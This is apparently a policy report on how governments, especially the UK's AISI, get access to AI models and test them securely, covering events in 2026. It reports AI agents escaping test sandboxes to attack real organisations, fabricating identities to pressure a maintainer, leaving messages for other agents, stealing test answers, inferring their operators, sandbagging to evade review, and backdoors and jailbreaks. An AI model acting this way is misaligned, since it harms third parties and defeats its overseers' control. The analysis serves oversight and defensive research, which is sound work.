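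The researchers then tested whether an attacker could undo the filtering. They fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed, most of which are in public databases, and the models regained almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one H100, which costs just under $80. Training that model takes about 4,700 chip-hours, counted the same way, so undoing the safeguard takes less than half a percent of the chip-hours of the original run.

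Language models show a similar pattern. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained without texts on dangerous biology resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, far more than safeguards added after training usually withstand. Yet Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack would cost only about $50 if the attacker already had suitable data. Scale AI and several partners also report that harmful knowledge can persist in biology models trained on filtered data, and that common techniques can recover it.

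None of this work could have been done through a remote service, because the researchers had to choose the training data, keep otherwise identical models with and without the filter, and alter the weights afterwards. They also withheld the weights and the fine-tuning code, which is easier when the whole experiment stays on a public machine.

The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes. Their tests also measure how well a model predicts the properties of viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to use those scores to estimate the risk that someone will build a weapon.

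### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models also pose distinct risks, which a country with suitable chips can measure directly. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block suspicious requests and ban users, but these safeguards don't work on copies of an open-weight model running elsewhere. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

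An evaluator restricted to open-weight models would still be unable to test the most capable systems. In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models. It gave two Chinese open-weight models and a series of closed ones 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also ran them on *The Last Ones*, the simulated attack on a company network. AISI then matched each open model with the closed model that had the most similar results and compared their release dates.

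GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the longer network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks and did worse on the network attack. AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025.

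A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If the length of hacking task that the best models can complete doubles every three to five months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that closed models can handle tasks roughly two to five times as long as open models can. The lag estimate covers only hacking, and AISI thinks it may slightly understate the open models' ability because AISI did not tune its setup to them.

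AISI compared the open models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. It found that open models had caught up with February's frontier, but they might not catch up with April's as quickly.

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, soon provided a partial test. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before the planned release of its weights. The table compares K3 with GLM-5.2 and with the most capable closed American models of the time.

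| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in *The Last Ones*, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model took full control of the target program, out of 41 | Not compared here | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench is a public set of 41 tasks in which a model receives a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser and tries to turn it into a working attack. K3 was well behind on average, but it completed *The Last Ones* once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The two best closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten. The lag for open-weight models therefore looks short for completing the attack at all, but longer for completing it reliably.

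The assessment also shows that evaluators may need to test an open-weight model before its weights are public. K3's weights had not yet been released, so the evaluators had to test it on somebody else's servers, and UK AISI and CAISI report that the hosting arrangements limited which tests they ran. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. After that, anyone with enough chips could run a fuller set of tests.

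This timing is the main weakness of relying on open weights. AISI values the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare. Tests of today's closed models show them what attackers may soon be able to download. An evaluator that has to wait for the weights gets them on the same day as attackers, so it can still measure the danger accurately but loses the months of warning.

### What carries over to closed models

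Evaluators can learn a good deal about closed models from some results on small or open-weight ones. Negative results generally transfer better than positive ones. Reading transcripts failed to expose Cedar, which a small team had built from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so an evaluator would need a good reason to trust the same method with a stronger model. Fine-tuning's success is less certain to carry over, since a flaw that depends on a password may be unusually easy to remove. A model that underperformed to protect its own goals might resist fine-tuning.

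The artificial flaw may also have made detection harder than it would be in practice. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A model that planned to underperform without such training might show this in its written reasoning.

Results are also more convincing when they hold across many model sizes or for a model from another developer. The poisoning study has some evidence of both kinds. The number of poisoned documents required stayed nearly constant while model size grew more than twentyfold. Souly and colleagues also found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, an old closed model. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach it to switch into German at a trigger phrase. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make this work more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning data contained 1,000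 examples or 100,000.

Still, the largest model in that study was trained with about one five-thousandth of the compute at which California's law begins to apply. The backdoors were also simple, and later training weakened them. In GPT-3.5-turbo, the German trigger failed most of the time after training on 50 to 100 corrective examples. It is an open question whether a more harmful backdoor would survive the much longer training that a commercial model goes through, and only tests on such models can settle it.

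Of the tests a country can run on its own machines, those of biology models are the most realistic. Specialised biology models are much smaller than frontier chatbots, and developers usually publish their weights. An evaluator can therefore examine the same weights an attacker would download, and fine-tune them in the same way.

Studying a similar open model, however thoroughly, leaves part of a closed system untested. The public uses a closed model with filters, account checks and monitoring, all of which run on the developer's servers. An evaluator can test those only through the developer's service.

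## Who decides access to closed models

The developer of a closed model decides who may test it, but the developer's government can overrule that decision or pressure the company. In the spring of 2026, AISI had better access to American models than most other foreign government bodies. In September it lacked access to at least one leading model, and in October a minister announced that AISI was testing the latest generation.

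### How an evaluator gets in

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to The Indian Express. A developer with such an agreement still decides, in practice, which models to share and how early. It gives the testers credentials for a service that runs on its own machines or those of a cloud host, and it can cancel those credentials.

Ordinary credentials are often not enough to evaluate a closed model, because safeguards interfere with measuring the model underneath. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the version for general use, has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for requests connected with hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic deliberately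 set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well.

A tester who asked for help with an attack through an ordinary Fable account would therefore learn mostly about the classifiers and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. To measure the model's full hacking ability, an evaluator needs Mythos or a version of Fable without the classifiers, which only Anthropic can supply.

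Access to the weights or the model's internal activity is even rarer. A developer can agree to testing but withhold that access, keep the safeguards on, or hand the model over too late for a long test. The developer's government can intervene in any of these decisions, with a legal order or a request that the company is reluctant to refuse.

Even early access gives an evaluator no power to stop a release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate on 16 June in which one peer said AISI had found ways around an Anthropic model's safeguards before launch. The peer said some of these could have produced instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch but did not discuss those findings. When the peer asked for a legal power to delay launches,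 the minister defended the existing system, in which each industry's regulator handles AI in its own field.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the same testing more favourably. AISI, the US government and others together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unblocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Both accounts could be true, since a technique that works for one kind of request is much easier to find than a universal one.

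The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing, although Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had set up similar institutes.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump set out a procedure for early government access in an executive order in June. The opening of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and the procedure is voluntary. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a law firm's summary, explains that officials had until 1 August to design a framework under which a developer may:

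- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Another law firm's summary, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, adds that officials must use a classified test of hacking ability to set the threshold for a covered model. It quotes a clause stating that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

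If AISI counts as a trusted partner, under this procedure it would get a model after the US government, which would also help decide whether AISI got it at all. The public cannot check how the procedure treats allied governments. In August a White House official told CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House still had not published it.

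### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Within two weeks of signing the voluntary order, the administration used a compulsory power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received an export-control directive to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

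Another law firm's analysis, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the American use of export controls to keep foreigners from frontier models. The executive order's clause against mandatory licensing did not prevent the directive, presumably because the clause limits only what officials can do under its own section of the order.

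The government gave no specific reason in its letter, so the detailed public account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the dispute. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it.

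Anthropic argued that the government would essentially halt new releases across the industry if it recalled every model with such a narrow weakness. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

Part of the difficulty was that developers and governments had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. Without an agreed threshold for government action, a foreign evaluator cannot predict when it might lose access to a model during a test.

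On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable became available again worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The only government researchers Anthropic names as having tested the new safeguards are from CAISI.

Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters and cited by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Under the terms, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a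 two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". Some European lawmakers called the US power to impose such controls a "kill switch" and an argument for European AI sovereignty.

Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to work with government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The promise of compute complicates the case for sovereign compute, because a developer that wants a government to test its models can also supply the chips. Having its own chips does not give a government access to a model that the developer withholds.

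That month, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delay the full public launch, and OpenAI complied without a legal order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not quite the process the company thought best.

The minister told the Lords that the British government was in touch with Washington about the June controls but would not comment on American export decisions. AISI had finished its tests before launch, so it had already learned a good deal about both models. But Anthropic describes the directive as covering every foreign national and mentions no exception for allied governments. Having its own hardware would not have exempted AISI, because the ban depended on the tester's nationality.

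### The models AISI did not get in September

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. According to The Indian Express, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. AISI had therefore lost the special treatment it received in the spring.

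Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. In its launch announcement, the company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to the Greek news site Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. That suggests the government had some say in who got the model. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. When an opposition leader raised the matter in the Commons, Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied with a general remark about AI's risks and benefits to national security, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

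AISI still had access to other leading models. The Cabinet Office said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. De Zoete made the same point in his letter and argued that AISI's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to warn the government about what AI can do, since the best models from rival companies often have similar abilities. It is weaker if the aim is to find flaws in a particular model. AISI had recently published findings on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in Mythos 5, and testing GPT-6 Astra could not have shown whether Mythos 5.1 behaved the same way.

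The evidence for a wider loss of access is weaker. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

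Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official also confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. The request very probably happened, since officials from both governments confirmed it. OpenAI's response is less clear, because neither the company nor the British government has confirmed that AISI lacked access to GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna.

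The American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Bloomberg described it as a change. The official's description could fit AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, but only if American testers had already finished with that model. The description also resembles the June order's procedure, so the White House may simply have been applying its unpublished framework.

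The security argument has some force, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help its first user fix them before attackers learn about them. Australia disclosed an example of the risk that same week: an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health-data site in June.

However, the companies launched these models on 22 September. If ordinary customers could use them from that day, AISI could presumably have bought access too, so the request mainly deprived it of early testing and versions with weaker safeguards. AISI could not have bought access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had limited that model to selected American organisations.

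No report describes the request as a legal order, so either company could in principle have refused it. According to Enikos, the companies had to choose between withholding models from AISI and risking the White House's displeasure. Anthropic had particular reason to be careful because the June directive had taken effect immediately and forced it to switch off its two newest models.

### How access returned

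The Telegraph was first to report a reversal, on 11 October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises its report that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The newspaper credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister.

Narayan confirmed part of this the next day. He said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue because of "the conversations we've had", but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". According to The Indian Express, ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely.

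Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back models, so a test of a Google model does not show that AISI received them. In December, AISI published its network tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, which is firm evidence that it had access to OpenAI's models. Neither Narayan's statement nor the account of the Telegraph report establishes that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

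It is also unclear whether lobbying restored AISI's access. If the White House only wanted to test the models first, as its official said, AISI would have regained access after those tests anyway. This explanation fits the timing of the 22 September launches, since the Telegraph report appeared 19 days later and the June order allows the government a head start of up to 30 days. It fits Mythos 5.1 less well, because that model had launched 40 days before the report. British negotiators may also have offered something in return, but neither government has published an account of the talks.

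### Comparing access with compute

These events are a rough test of how much national compute matters for access to closed models. Around the end of August, AISI was testing OpenAI's best model before release. During September it had no access to at least Mythos 5.1, and by 12 October it was testing the latest generation. Britain's computing capacity can hardly have changed much in those six weeks, because governments take months or years to buy and install a large supercomputer.

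Britain's machines therefore did not prevent the loss, and new ones very probably did not bring the recovery. American companies and, according to the reports, the White House made the decisions that mattered. Isambard-AI was still useful for open-weight model research, which did not need anyone's permission.

A comparison with the American evaluator supports the same conclusion. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, puts the American body's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's. It uses a new name for the body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AISI was much better funded, but the White House could ask American companies to let its own testers go first.

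The test has serious limits, since it covers one country, a few companies and about six weeks. It also cannot show whether Britain's existing compute helped in the negotiations, because that compute was there throughout. The public record would look the same whether or not British officials pointed to the country's data centres or promised to build more. A better test would compare allied countries that wanted the same model at the same time but had different amounts of compute.

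The Mythos tests in the spring come closest to that comparison. They suggest that AISI's expertise and relationships helped it get access, because similar institutes in other allied countries did not get the model. But Britain differed from those countries in many other ways, including its close intelligence ties with the United States.

The British government has drawn a different lesson from its dependence, one that concerns leverage more than testing. In the June debate, the minister said the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI: £500 million in British AI companies and £1.1 billion in a hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chips. The aim was to develop technologies that other countries could not do without.

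One peer, Lord Tarassenko, wanted the Alan Turing Institute to lead the training of a British model, which he estimated would cost millions of pounds. AISI could study such a model without foreign permission, but it would still need access to the American models that British people and companies use.

### Legal powers and embedded assessors

Parliament had begun to question the voluntary system before Politico's report. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering legal requirements (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). The chair was responding to a July incident in which OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Around the start of December, the prime minister was still relying on cooperation. 10 Downing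 Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes him asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, either when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is following the law or to investigate serious risks across the Union. Access can be through the developer's remote service or other technical means, and can include source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from 2 August 2026.

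The Commission might not need its own AI chips for this, because it could test the model through the developer's service. The threat of a fine also gives a company a reason to cooperate that AISI's agreements lack. But the Act is aimed at models on the European market, so it would probably not cover a model restricted to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was. A company could also face contradictory orders if the US government barred foreigners from accessing a model that the Commission wanted to test.

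Some private evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

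These assessors may see more than a tester who has only a login, but they depend more on the company. The table compares the four routes. The entries on who can stop access are partly inferences from the events of 2026.

| Route | Who can stop access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's voluntary agreements | The developer, or the US government by order or request | AISI publishes findings |
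| EU AI Act | The developer, at the risk of a fine, or the US government by order | The Commission, subject to confidentiality rules |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, or the US government by order | METR; Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, or the US government by order | The assessors; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

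The June directive applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a similar directive could also cut off access for a non-American assessor embedded in the company.

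## Keeping tests and model weights secure

When a developer shares a closed model with a government for testing, the model's weights could leak, as could the government's secret test questions and the results, which show the model's weaknesses. Since the summer of 2026, developers and governments have also had to guard against the model itself, because agents under test have attacked the systems of people uninvolved in the test.

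### Secret tests

If a developer learned an evaluator's questions, it could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would be much less informative. Foreign spies may also want the questions that draw on classified knowledge. The results can be just as sensitive, since they can reveal a model's known vulnerabilities and defences, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They rate accidental exposure of evaluation data as a high risk. Their study, which Google supported, covers private evaluators, but a government's test data is at least as attractive to a thief.

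When an evaluator tests a closed model through a remote service, every question goes to machines run by the developer or its cloud host. A contract can forbid the company from keeping or reading the questions, but the evaluator has little ability to check whether it complies. A national supercomputer does not change where the questions go unless the model weights are moved onto it, though it can store questions, transcripts and results out of a commercial operator's reach.

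Not all of AISI's work has that protection. Its research platform runs on Amazon's cloud, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026), so the US Cloud Act could apply to its data.

AISI found a more immediate weakness in its own setup. Over two weeks, its engineers used AI models to look for flaws in a copy of the platform that held no real data. One model, starting with an ordinary researcher's access, found a way to reach other researchers' work by combining five steps. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw, which cost less than £150 in tokens to find. The real platform had the same flaw, which AISI has since fixed. A basic commercial alert system detected nothing during the exercise, although a more advanced one flagged some of the activity.

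Moving the platform to a government building would not have removed this flaw, which came from how AISI had configured access. A national facility protects an evaluator from the cloud company's staff and, to some extent, from foreign courts, but not from the evaluator's own mistakes.

The agent being tested can also reveal information about the test. In April 2026 AISI described placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI points out that an agent that can contact outside services might include such details in its requests. An agent that realises it is being tested may also change its behaviour, which would undermine the result even if nothing leaked.

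### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in ten of those runs, agents went outside the simulation and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

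The worst of these actions targeted an open-source project. The agent submitted harmful code and invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on alert humans.

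Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and the runs were not fully independent because some agents built on what others had left behind.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them what they must not do online. It was also testing both models without the developers' usual cyber safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within its scope. That only partly explains the agents' behaviour, since they sometimes acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

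The agents used a connection that AISI had left open. They did not break out of their sandboxes or attack AISI's internal systems. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team noticed it only on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. The team then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

AISI's case is hard to explain as a publicity stunt, because the institute had no product to sell and GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. Some commentators had wondered whether the summer's incidents were staged to advertise the developers' tools, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

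### Whether it mattered who owned the hardware

The runs took place on virtual machines in AISI's research environment. AISI built its research platform on Amazon's cloud, so those machines were probably Amazon's. The models presumably ran on servers their developers chose.

Other organisations' failures that year help show whether a different owner would have made a difference. The Indian Express describes two that became public in July. One occurred in OpenAI's internal testing, and Anthropic found the other when it reviewed more than 141,000 hacking evaluations. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (Singh) reports another lapse at OpenAI in September.

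| Incident | Whose environment | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | AISI's, probably on Amazon's cloud | AISI had allowed internet access and was not monitoring the agents live |
| OpenAI, made public in July | OpenAI's own | Agents exploited weaknesses in the test environment and took test answers from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, made public in July | Outside testing organisations' | Misconfigured environments let models onto the internet, where they gained access to three organisations' systems |
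| OpenAI, September | OpenAI's own | A research model exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access |

Agents reached the internet from environments run by a government body, a developer and outside testers. In each case, they could do so because somebody had left a connection open or failed to close it properly. Who owned the hardware made no visible difference. If AISI had run the same test on Isambard-AI with the same internet access, the agents could have done the same things.

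A national facility can offer a network with no route to the internet, and staff who answer to the government can enforce that isolation. But a cloud customer can also cut its machines off from the internet, so the institute did not need a new facility to fix the problem.

### The layers of a test environment

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. Several of its teams spent weeks working on new safeguards with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and AISI resumed most of its testing around 1 October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause covered most of September, when AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. Even if Anthropic had supplied that model on launch day, AISI could not have run its riskiest tests on it for several weeks.

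The sandbox is the innermost layer of protection. Evaluators cannot assume it is secure, so in March 2026 AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out. AISI's sandboxes were not breached in July, but they were not designed to block traffic that AISI had allowed.

With network limits, an evaluator can let the agent connect only to the few services the task requires. AISI already did this in all its other evaluations. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models on its simulated networks and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Staff must now justify internet access each time.

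Monitoring has to work while the agent is running. In July AISI relied on general security software, which raised an alarm only after data had started to leave. AISI has now introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in August that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

Access control limits what each person and program can reach. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access their task requires and making their credentials expire automatically, because attackers can use old accounts that still work. On a shared machine, the operator also has to keep users, or tenants, apart. The flaw AISI found in its cloud platform was a failure of this kind.

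Finally, AISI now checks that a task can be solved within the rules, and it designs tests assuming that a capable model may go beyond them.

It is hard to know how long these measures will be enough. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had, though only in simulations. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the two Astra models did original security research on their own while breaking into AISI's Zero Energy network in December. An evaluator can no longer rely on a barrier just because it has no known flaws, since the agent may find new ones.

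The configuration mistake in that test affected only the simulated network, but it shows that such errors still happen after a security overhaul. Other evaluators have had trouble too. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that in October, agents in an outside organisation's evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data.

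These failures have given developers a reason to set conditions for outside evaluators. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and then imposed new requirements on the organisations that run them, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. An evaluator could now lose access for poor security alone. The requirements are sensible, but they also give the company being tested a say in how its evaluator works.

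### How secure model weights need to be

Stolen weights are a more lasting problem than a leaked test because a developer cannot recall copies of its model, whereas an evaluator can write new questions. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The scale has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker the defences can probably stop.

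| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's routine operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

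RAND concluded in 2024 that developers would need years more work before they could withstand the most capable states. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model. The new standard, roughly equivalent to SL3, was meant to stop most criminals and corporate spies, but not state programmes that target the company specifically.

Outsiders cannot easily check what level of security a developer has reached, because a detailed account of its defences would help attackers. The evidence from 2026 is indirect. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system and reported them in October, three weeks after the company had resumed training with tighter controls. They were looking for ways an AI model might escape, not ways someone might steal it, but preventing either depends on controlling what can pass in and out of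 a network.

AI has also changed what an attacker can do with a given budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy cost $168, much less than the $1,000 budget that RAND assumed for an amateur. An amateur could not simply repeat that attack with a public model against a real laboratory that has human defenders. Still, defences that could stop a lone professional in 2024 may not stop one now.

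The size of the weights gives defenders one advantage. Those of a trillion-parameter model come to about 8 trillion bits. The time to copy them out is:

time = size of the weights ÷ speed of the connection

At a billion bits per second, an ordinary speed for a business connection, copying the weights takes a little over two hours. If the facility limits outgoing traffic to a million bits per second, it takes about three months, and a thief would have to go unnoticed throughout. An evaluator could still receive the model's text answers at that speed. A thief who can compress the weights or carry out a disk would need less time, so the facility also has to control who enters the building.

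A nationally controlled facility can add vetted staff, guards and advice from the state's intelligence agencies. But it holds a second copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target, and the developer has to trust a facility it does not run. The risk grows with the depth of the tests. Hurel and colleagues rate access that lets a tester change the weights as the most dangerous type overall and access to a model's answers as among the least dangerous, although a competitor can use large numbers of answers to train an imitation.

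### Isambard-AI and Venado

Hardware does little to determine a supercomputer's security. For example, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Venado at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico both use Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips.

Isambard-AI is an open research machine. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's draft programme for its 2026 conference includes academics working on air pollution and a Welsh language model, start-ups simulating racing cars, and AISI. To serve such a range of users, the machine has to let many people log in from outside and run their own software. Its operator can separate users from one another, and the programme includes a talk on isolating tenants' network traffic for sensitive research. But a developer worried about state spies would probably not put its best model there without a separately secured section.

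Venado is on a classified network shared by three American nuclear weapons laboratories. In its first year, when it was more open, researchers used it to study materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid, according to ExecutiveGov. After it moved to the classified network in early 2025, they turned to subjects such as the ageing of plutonium. The government made the change within about a year of Venado's launch without replacing the chips, but research that requires open collaboration had to go elsewhere.

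The move allowed Venado to run a closed model. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on the machine (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025). By August, Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Since o3 ran on Venado's own chips inside a classified network, a copy of its weights must have been on that network.

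This does not show who controlled the weights. Laboratory staff may have been able to examine and retrain the model, which would let them do white-box research. Or OpenAI may have supplied it in a sealed form that staff could only query, which would keep their questions private but give them little else.

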